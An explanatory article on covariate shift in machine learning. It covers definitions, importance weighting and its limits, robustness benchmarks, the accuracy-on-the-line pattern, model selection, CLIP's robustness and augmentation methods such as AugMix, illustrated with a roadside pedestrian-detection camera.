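# Robustness to covariate shift when data from the target setting is scarce

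## What is covariate shift, and why not collect the missing data?

Covariate shift is a change in a machine-learning model's inputs between training and use, while the correct output for each input stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable, and the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the phrase "covariate shift" in 2000. Textbook machine-learning methods assume that training data and later data come from the same distribution, so their guarantees no longer hold once the inputs change. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time people may be sending different spam.

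Another example is a roadside camera with a classifier that reports whether a pedestrian is in the frame. Its developers trained it mostly on daytime photographs, but the city that buys it runs it mostly at night. Night photographs have different pixel values, but what counts as a pedestrian is the same.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for an input, such as a photograph, and y for its label, such as "pedestrian". The *source distribution* S is the one the training data came from, and the *target distribution* T is the one the model meets in use. Covariate shift is the case where

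P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x) and P_S(y | x) = P_T(y | x).

The literature has not always agreed on this. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions then in print and found one under which P(y | x) changes, which is the reverse. They proposed separate names for separate cases. (Their "prior probability shift" now usually goes by the name of label shift.)

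| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | More of the frames come from night-time |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | A disease becomes commoner, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x) | A bank changes its definition of fraud |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues restricted covariate shift to problems in which the inputs cause the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift to problems in which the label causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. Later surveys, including *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), keep the two equations but drop the causal condition. The distinction from concept shift matters most in practice, because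 under concept shift some of the old labels are wrong for the new setting and no treatment of the inputs can correct them.

Covariate shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged, so it does not harm a model that represents P(y | x) correctly, as Amos Storkey points out in a chapter of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Real models only approximate P(y | x), so they can fail when the inputs shift. A straight line fitted to a curve is close to it where the training points are dense and farther from it elsewhere. A flexible neural network can follow any curve, but where there are few training points, little constrains its predictions.

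### Spurious features and missing combinations

A *spurious feature* is one that predicts the label in the training data but not in the target setting. Liu and colleagues treat spurious correlation as separate from covariate shift. The distinction is less clear when some combinations of features are absent from the training data.

Suppose the camera's developers have 1,000 photographs. The 500 with a pedestrian were all taken at a crossing at night, and the 500 without one were all taken on an empty road by day. The rule "dark means pedestrian" classifies every photograph in this set correctly. In use, half the frames contain a pedestrian, and the frames with and without pedestrians are each split evenly between day and night, so the rule is right half the time. This is covariate shift by the definition above, because the correct label for any complete photograph is unchanged, but the camera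 now sees dark empty streets and pedestrians in daylight, which were missing from the training set. For brightness alone, the same change is a concept shift, because the relation between brightness and the label has changed, with P(pedestrian | dark) falling from 1 to 1/2.

The same thing happens in tables of numbers. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a training set that contains only the rows where an irrelevant column happens to equal the answer. A model trained on these rows can copy the column, and it fails when the other rows are included again.

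Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, offer a more useful division. They look at features z that do not cause the label, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in use. *Diversity shift* comes from values of z that occur in only one of the two settings. *Correlation shift* comes from values that occur in both but go with different labels. For features with discrete values, their measures are

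D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over z with p(z)q(z) = 0,

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, summed over the remaining z.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. With brightness as z, the crossing example has a correlation shift of 0.5 and no diversity shift. If the developers had only daytime photographs and 70% of the frames in use were taken at night, diversity shift would be 0.35. Both measures are zero if only the proportions change, from mostly day to mostly night, and pedestrians are as common at each hour as before.

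The kind of shift affects the choice of method. Ye and colleagues compared 15 algorithms designed for shifted data with ordinary training on seven datasets, and none did consistently better on both kinds of shift. One of them, invariant risk minimisation, tries to learn features whose relation to the label is the same across several training environments. On Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour predicts the label in training but is misleading in testing, it reached 60.2% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it reached 85.4%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary training. These results are from 2021 and used small networks, and the ranking may well differ for larger ones.

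### Importance weighting

Where the training data contain every condition but in the wrong proportions, statisticians have a standard correction. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x),

so that examples which are commoner in use than in training count for more. The reasoning is short. The expected loss in use is the sum, over all x, of P_T(x) times the expected loss at x. Multiply and divide each term by P_S(x), and the sum becomes an average over the source distribution of w(x) times the loss. The step needs P(y | x) to be the same on both sides. Weights that depend on x alone do not disturb it, as Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*.

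Take the camera again, with these figures:

| | Day | Night | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 90% | 10% | 7% |
| Share of frames in use | 30% | 70% | 19% |
| Error rate | 5% | 25% | |
| Weight | 1/3 | 7 | |

The classifier's error rate in each condition is unchanged, but its average error rises from 7% to 19% because most of its inputs now come from the harder condition. Applying the weights to the training data gives the same 19%: 0.9 × 1/3 × 5% + 0.1 × 7 × 25% = 19%. To calculate the weights, the developers need to know how often each condition occurs in use, but they don't need labels from the city. They can also train with the weighted loss, which pushes the model to improve at night.

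Weighting the examples unequally reduces the effective sample size. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) uses a standard measure of this, which, expressed as a number of examples, is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each example. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 900 have a weight of 1/3 and the 100 taken at night have a weight of 7. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 5,000, or 200. The night photographs carry 70% of the total weight, and any peculiarity among them counts seven times as much as it would without weighting.

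Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that additional input features never raise the effective sample size. Suppose that rain shifts in the same proportions as darkness and independently of it. The weights multiply, and the effective sample size of the 1,000 photographs falls to 40. With five such factors, it falls below one. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that even a shift in an input irrelevant to the label changes the weights and can add variance without giving the model any useful information.

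Their remedy is to compress the input, keeping only what is relevant to the label, and compute the weights from the compressed features. Under their conditions, an upper bound on the excess error shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−β/(2β+p)) for p raw inputs, and as n^(−β/(2β+d)) for d compressed features. Here β measures how smooth the underlying functions are. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 2⁵² times as much data for 100 raw inputs, but 16 times as much for four compressed features. The gain depends on the compression losing nothing relevant, which is hard to check in a setting without labels.

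Deep networks raise a separate difficulty, because importance weighting can lose most of its effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights as unequal as 256 to 1. The weights changed the networks' decisions considerably early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after many passes through the data. On an average test image, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, where each model's answer was a majority vote of nine runs. Among runs that shared a weighting and differed only in their random start, 78% agreed. A likely explanation is that once a network classifies every training example correctly, the weights can no longer make it accept some errors to avoid others. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*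 (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later analyzed the effect formally.

L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of the weights' influence, but the strength of the correction then depends on an unrelated setting. Byrd and Lipton weighted classes rather than inputs, so their evidence applies to covariate shift only by analogy. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, attempted a direct test, but all the models scored about 50% on a two-way choice, so the comparison is uninformative.

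### Outside the support of the training data

As night photographs become rarer, their weights grow and the set is worth fewer examples. If night photographs make up 1% of the 1,000, each has a weight of 70 and the set is worth about 20 examples. At 0.1%, the single night photograph has a weight of 700 and the set is worth about two. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes this kind of instability in finite samples, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) deals with ratios that have no upper limit. With no night photographs, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

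The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Importance weighting requires the target distribution's support to lie inside the source's. This condition is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling (*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, 2025).

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the source distribution determines P(y | x) only where the source has some probability. Elsewhere P(y | x) could take any value, so its average over the target could fall anywhere in a range that widens with the share of the target the source misses. For the camera, daytime data establish that the daytime error is 5%. The error at night could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average error in use could be anything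 from 1.5% to 71.5%, however many more daytime photographs are collected.

Outside the support of the training data, any conclusion requires an assumption. Even calling the change covariate shift assumes that P(y | x) is the same there, which nobody can check from the source data. In *Projection and Projectability*, David Corfield connects this with the philosophical problem of induction, asking what about some properties entitles people to project a correlation to other times and places. The philosophers he discusses look for the answer in background knowledge.

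Every model contains some assumption of this sort, whether or not its developers chose it. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut connected regions out of 40 regression datasets, trained models on the remaining data and tested them on the missing regions. They compared a model that adds up smooth functions of single features and pairs of features with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The smooth model lost significantly less performance in the gaps (p = 0.006). Both had the same data, so the advantage came from the form of the model. Smoothness was a good assumption for those datasets, but it would fail for a quantity that jumps inside the gap.

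### Why collection cannot be exhaustive

When there is a single known gap, the best solution is usually to collect the missing data. A few hundred labelled night photographs would help the city more than any method that does without them. Collection becomes impractical when there are many gaps. Photographs can vary in light, weather, season, road surface, camera height, lens, traffic, clothing, crowding and background. If each of these ten factors has five values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A collection of 1.3 million photographs would cover at most 13% of them, and real collections cover less because they cluster around ordinary conditions. An eleventh factor with five values would raise the total to nearly 49 million. Some inputs that matter, such as next year's spam, cannot be collected because they do not exist yet.

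Varied training data can still help, because it can cover a target setting that varies less. Cohen, Shulman and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Dynamic Networks for Covariate Shift Robustness*, trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on plain handwritten digits. A standard network had an error rate of 41.9%, compared with 25.4% for their best method. When they trained on the handwritten digits and tested on the house numbers, every method did very poorly, which they attributed to the much greater variation among the house numbers.

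An assumption can reduce the number of combinations needed. Suppose that each of the ten factors adds a fixed amount to the quantity the model predicts, regardless of the other nine. Without noise, 41 well-chosen combinations are then enough to determine the predicted quantity for all 9.8 million: one baseline, plus four further values for each factor. If every pair of factors may also interact, the number is 761. No one would assume this of raw pixels, but such reductions are why researchers look for structure before collecting more data.

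### What can stand in for target data

Tamang and colleagues sort the usual methods by the target data they use. Transfer learning uses labelled target data. Domain adaptation uses unlabelled target data and assumes some overlap with the source. Domain generalization uses no target data. As target data become scarcer, the missing information has to come from somewhere else. The three main candidates are knowledge of which changes do not matter, a model trained on more data, and data from other settings.

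Knowledge of harmless changes usually takes the form of a *label-preserving transformation*, a change to an input that doesn't change its correct label. For example, darkening a photograph does not remove the pedestrian in it. *Augmentation* builds this knowledge into the training set by adding altered or synthetic examples. The aim is often *invariance*, which means that the model f gives the same output before and after a transformation t, so f(t(x)) = f(x). Sometimes the output should instead change in step with the input, which is called *equivariance*. If the task is to outline the pedestrian, moving the image to the left should move the outline to the left. A *consistency loss* is a training penalty for giving different outputs on two versions of the same input. Because it compares the outputs with each other and not with a correct label, it can be used on unlabeled examples.

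Such knowledge can be wrong or missing. Turning an image upside down doesn't change whether it shows a cat, but it does turn a 6 into a 9. Cohen and colleagues set augmentation aside partly because it needs prior knowledge that "may not be available for every task".

A model trained on broader data may already handle the conditions that a small dataset lacks. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's outputs provide information that the student's own labels do not, but only on the inputs chosen for both models to process.

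The remaining candidate is *out-of-distribution data*, which comes from outside the source distribution and may also come from outside the target distribution. For example, night photographs of animals contain no pedestrians but show how darkness changes an image. Their usefulness depends on darkness affecting images of pedestrians and animals in much the same way.

Researchers commonly test these substitutes on a few public datasets:

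- ImageNet: about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual source distribution.
- ImageNet-V2: a fresh test set whose makers repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that its makers selected because a standard network misclassified them.
- ImageNet-R: paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
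- ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-C: ImageNet test photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage, at five strengths.
- WILDS: a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, among them medical images, satellite images and text.

Not all of these are pure covariate shift. Ye and colleagues estimated a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, although a person can hardly tell the two apart. Models with higher ordinary test accuracy tend to score higher on the variants too, so many comparisons use *effective robustness*, the accuracy on shifted data above what a model's ordinary test accuracy would predict.

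## How can robustness to an unseen shift be measured?

Researchers can't test a model on conditions they have no data from, so they test it on a different shift for which they do have data. They train the model on one distribution, then measure its accuracy on held-out examples from that distribution and on a test set from somewhere else. The city with the roadside camera wants to know how its model will perform next winter, but a benchmark can only measure performance under some other change. The result is therefore useful to the city only if robustness to one change helps predict robustness to another.

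### What each kind of benchmark tests

With synthetic benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, experimenters know the correct labels and can control how much they damage the images. Benchmarks of natural variation use unaltered images collected differently from the training images. ObjectNet, for example, shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints. Many things change at once in these benchmarks, and nobody can list them all.

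A benchmark can also hold out whole sites or devices, which is closest to the city's problem. *WILDS* (2020) contains several datasets of this kind. In iWildCam, the task is to identify the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the test photographs come from cameras that are not in the training set. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumour tissue in slides, and the test slides come from a hospital that is not in the training set and uses different staining and imaging methods.

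Success on one kind of robustness benchmark is poor evidence of success on another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, and most techniques designed to improve robustness did not improve it on the natural test sets.

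The selection of test sets also affects the scores. WILDS includes only datasets on which standard models lose a lot of accuracy and leaves out real shifts that did little harm, so its average drop is not an estimate of the drop in accuracy at a typical new site. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that weaker models score close to chance on this set and that scores rise steeply among stronger ones.

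### Accuracy on the line

When researchers plot many models by source accuracy and target accuracy, the points often fall close to a line. For 78 ordinary ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, Taori and colleagues found an R² that rounds to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to more than 3,000 trained models and several other shifts. The R² was 0.98 for satellite images from later years and above 0.99 for new versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Changing the architecture, training for longer or adding source data moved a model along the same line.

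The line is straight only after a rescaling that stretches the ends of the accuracy scale. Miller and colleagues used Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and offered a simple model of why a line appears. Suppose two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. In the target setting, μ becomes αμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. A linear classifier with weights θ of length 1 has a source accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). Substituting the new centre and spread gives

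Φ⁻¹(acc_T) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_S) + b(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of that direction. The last term is then of order 1/√d, so all such classifiers lie near one line with slope α/γ. A model can leave the line if its training data contain information about Δ, which is one way pretraining on other data could help.

With a slope of 0.7, a source accuracy of 80% corresponds to a target accuracy of 72.2%, and 90% corresponds to 81.5%. A better classifier can therefore score nine points higher in the target setting without any special robustness.

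### Effective robustness

Effective robustness subtracts this expected gain. If L(x) is the target accuracy that the line predicts for source accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_T(f) − L(acc_S(f)).

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. Model A falls from 80% on the source to 75% on the target, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. On the line above, A has an effective robustness of 75 − 72.2 = 2.8 points, and B has 76 − 81.5 = −5.5 points. B is still the better choice for this target, because it gets one more image in a hundred right. Effective robustness helps researchers judge whether a training method raises target accuracy by more than the gain in source accuracy predicts, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model to use.

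For this reason Taori and colleagues also report *relative robustness*, the change in target accuracy when a technique is added to a given model. A technique can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50 models trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without this training.

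### Where the line fails

On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance on this two-class task, to 95% at the new one. Adding random Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit between accuracy before and after the shift, with an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their theoretical model, in which the two accuracies fall on a line if the shift increases the spread of the data but not if it changes the shape of the distribution. On iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

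*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. On such datasets, a developer who keeps only the models with the best source accuracy will discard the best ones for the target. Measuring how the two accuracies are related takes labelled target data, so a developer who has none cannot check for this and has to argue from similar shifts.

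### Choosing a model without target data

Training produces many candidate models, with different settings and stopping points, and somebody has to pick one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for unseen settings is incomplete until it specifies how to do this. They call the data from one setting a domain, and they compare three ways of choosing:

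- Source validation: keep back some examples from every training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave one domain out: train with each training domain missing in turn, and choose the settings that do best on the missing domains.
- Oracle: choose by accuracy on the target domain itself. This breaks the rules, but it shows how much a better choice could gain.

The DomainBed testbed applied these rules to nine algorithms on seven image datasets, which required training 45,900 networks. One algorithm was ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training data. The other eight were specialised methods, most of which try to make the model treat the training domains alike.

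| How the model was chosen | Ordinary training, average accuracy | Best specialised method, average accuracy | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, whichever rule was used to select the model. The rule made a large difference in the Colored MNIST columns, however. Invariant risk minimisation was almost 12 points ahead of ordinary training when the model was selected using target data, but level with it when only source data was used, because validation on source data could not identify the better model that the method could produce.

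*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes such failures to validation examples that contain the same spurious features as the training examples. A model that relies on those features therefore scores well on both sets.

Ordinary training was a strong baseline in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on most of the datasets, searched carefully for good settings and used random crops, flips and colour changes. This approach beat the best published result on all four datasets where they made the comparison. They note that the specialised methods behind those results might also improve with the same care.

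In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and reached a more favourable conclusion. Pretraining and augmentation gave large gains in many cases, although no method was best across all datasets and shifts. Much of the disagreement with DomainBed is probably about the baseline, because Wiles and colleagues count pretraining and augmentation as methods, whereas DomainBed's ordinary training already includes both.

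Results from medicine give little support to the specialised methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that they succeeded on Colored MNIST but performed poorly on real-world data in two large benchmarks. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) found that forcing a network to represent images from the Camelyon17 training hospitals alike worsened its representation of images from unseen hospitals.

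Pretraining also complicates measurement, because a target domain is not really unseen if the pretraining data included images like those in it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights, and warns about leaks of test information.

### How strong is the shift?

Most benchmarks test each shift at one strength, or average over several. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) made ten increasingly noisy copies of a set of handwritten digits. They trained networks on the clean digits and the mildest noise, using the ordinary method and more than 20 specialised ones, then tested them at every noise level.

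Small increases in noise changed the conclusions. Among ResNet-50 models chosen for their accuracy at noise level 4, ordinary training reached 97.4% at that level and spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, reached 97.8%. At level 6, ordinary training fell to 54.8% and spectral decoupling to 76.5%, a gap that a test at level 4 alone would not have shown.

The ranking also depended on the network. VREx, a method that penalises unequal losses across the training domains, was 12 points ahead of ordinary training at level 4 in a small network but 33 points behind in ResNet-50.

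Training on an extreme version of a shift does not always make a network robust to milder versions. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also coped with intermediate noise levels, but training on the largest rotations did not ensure good accuracy at smaller angles and could reduce it at the smallest. Testing the camera at dusk, under street lighting and in near darkness would therefore be more informative than a single "night" test.

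### Why is CLIP robust?

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, departed from the line that other models stay on. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, and it classifies a new image by comparing it with the names of the classes. CLIP lost about six points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while most ImageNet models of the time lost about 12.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet images. Networks trained on these images with captions were no more robust than networks trained on the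 same images with class labels.

Fang and colleagues then trained a network on 15 million web images without the text, and fine-tuned it on about 11% of those images, using labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average across the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. They concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness.

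That leaves open which property of the distribution helps. A model might learn features from varied images that also work in new conditions. Or the web might already contain the test conditions, in which case sketches and paintings are a shift for a model trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP.

### Removing the test styles from the training data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) added the ImageNet training set to LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. They first removed LAION's close matches to ImageNet-Sketch. For each ImageNet-Sketch image, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that training image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images.

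Training CLIP without the close matches lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The linear trend among ImageNet models predicts about 14% at the same source accuracy, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage over those models.

But the deletions left many other sketches in the data. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats could remain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style in a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, where a rendition is a drawing, painting or similar depiction. They used these labels to build classifiers, sorted LAION with them, and kept only the images classified with high confidence, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The 2023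 study had also built a training set without close matches to any of six test sets, but at least 6.4% of its images turned out to be renditions.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned versions of the usual benchmarks:

| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
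| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The proportional drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more natural images alone would not close the gap. This is strong evidence that CLIP's results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch depend on the drawings and paintings in its training data. The natural-only set also lacks ambiguous images, such as collages, which may explain some of the drop.

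The same experiment is evidence that CLIP is also robust to other shifts. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture, so training on renditions does not explain CLIP's advantage on these datasets. But the natural images still included unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, so those conditions may not have been new to the model either.

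The two studies are compatible, because a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of other things may be able to recognise a sketch of a dog. The 2023 study raised this possibility but did not test it. If it is true, training data need to include the new style, but not every object in that style.

### LAION-C and distortions the web lacks

Another approach is to invent distortions that are rare even on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C's distortions no longer qualify, since blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs are common in LAION. Their benchmark applies six artificial distortions at five strengths to images in 16 broad classes, producing about 131,000 test images. One distortion rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other images, and another covers it with small patches from other photographs. On a standard measure of distance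 between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

They tested 58 vision models and two general chat models. They also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. Some of the results are:

| Model or observer | All distortions | Mosaic | Patches ("Stickers") | Light and dark squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large vision model | 67.5% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 97.2% |
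| ViT-H, pretrained as CLIP on LAION | 57.3% | 45.2% | 24.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 36.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 38.1% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 19.9% | 28.0% | 7.0% | 23.4% |
| Best human observer | 55.2% | 58.0% | 35.7% | 63.4% |
| Average human observer | 47.0% | 50.8% | 29.1% | 53.1% |

The best models beat the best person overall, so their robustness extends beyond damage that is common on the web. Large models also did far better than the older ResNet-50. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the models that have since replaced them.

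High scores on LAION-C do not always mean that a model recognises the object. At full strength, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that some models identify the image from the remaining background, which is a spurious feature if it changes in the target setting. They also suggest that some models cope well with covered images because their training included filling in hidden parts of pictures. A distortion that is rare in the training images can still resemble the training task.

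To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, they fine-tuned the ViT-H model on training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy on the mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. This also shows that the benchmark could easily stop measuring robustness to unseen shifts if models were trained on its distortions, so they ask developers not to train on it.

### Is broad training data a fair source of robustness?

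A model that has already seen the target conditions is fine for someone who needs a working system. A web collection may contain night photographs before anyone knows that the system will be used at night. In the 2024 experiment, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Fang and colleagues likewise consider designing training sets a promising route to robustness.

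Contamination matters when people use a benchmark score to predict performance on a different shift. CLIP's accuracy on sketches is good evidence that it can handle sketches, but weaker evidence that it can handle a hospital's unfamiliar stain. Li, Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features of clean digits and compared it with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Both did well on clean digits, but with the mildest noise, CLIP's accuracy dropped over 40 points more than the ResNet's. On rotated digits, CLIP was only slightly worse than the ResNet at small and moderate angles, and much better at large ones. The researchers' explanation is that the kind of noise they added is very rare in CLIP's training images. If the training data are public, a developer can search them for the target condition before relying on a benchmark score.

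## When does hand-designed augmentation help in a new environment?

A city that has only daytime photographs can darken copies of them and train a model on both. The labels stay correct, but the copies lack the headlight glare, coloured street lighting and grainy shadows of real night photographs. Developers can apply a wide variety of changes and hope for general robustness, or choose changes that match what they know about the new setting.

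### AugMix

AugMix, a method from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, takes the approach of wide variety. Networks trained on a fixed distortion tend to memorise it, so AugMix alters each image differently every time:

1. Make three copies of the image. Apply a chain of one to three random operations to each, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one.
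3. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered version.
5. Train the model to label the original correctly, with a consistency loss across the three versions.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Mixing several short chains with the original adds variety while keeping the object visible.

If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the model's output probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, the training loss is

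L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂),

where L is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the distances of the three outputs from their mean M:

JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the roadside camera's model assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 and 0.3 on the altered versions, the penalty is about 0.14 before multiplying by λ. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, it is about 0.007.

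Hendrycks and colleagues added these components one at a time to a Wide ResNet, a type of image network. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C to the CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% |
| Mixed chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% |

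Random variety alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the improvement. On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4, on a scale where 100 is the error of AlexNet, a 2012 network. Error on uncorrupted images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the test corruptions to be new to the model, so they left out augmentations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as noise, blur, and changes in brightness or contrast.

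### Consistency when the label changes

AugMix's consistency loss is suitable only for transformations that preserve the label. If an altered image has a different correct answer, the loss pushes the model towards a mistake. For example, erasing one of two zebras from a photograph changes the correct answer to "How many zebras are there?" from two to one. The model should then be equivariant, meaning that its answer changes to match the image.

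Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, deal with this by comparing losses instead of outputs. Their method, DAIR, gives each altered example its own correct label and minimises

½ℓ + ½ℓ′ + λ(√ℓ − √ℓ′)²,

where ℓ is the loss on the original and ℓ′ is the loss on the altered example. The model can answer "two" to one image and "one" to the other without penalty, provided it gives both correct answers the same probability.

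The square roots make the penalty weaker when both losses are large, as they usually are early in training. For losses of 1 and 0, the plain difference and the DAIR penalty are both 1, but for losses of 4 and 1, the difference is 3 while the penalty is still 1. The model can therefore learn the basic task before the penalty strongly enforces consistency.

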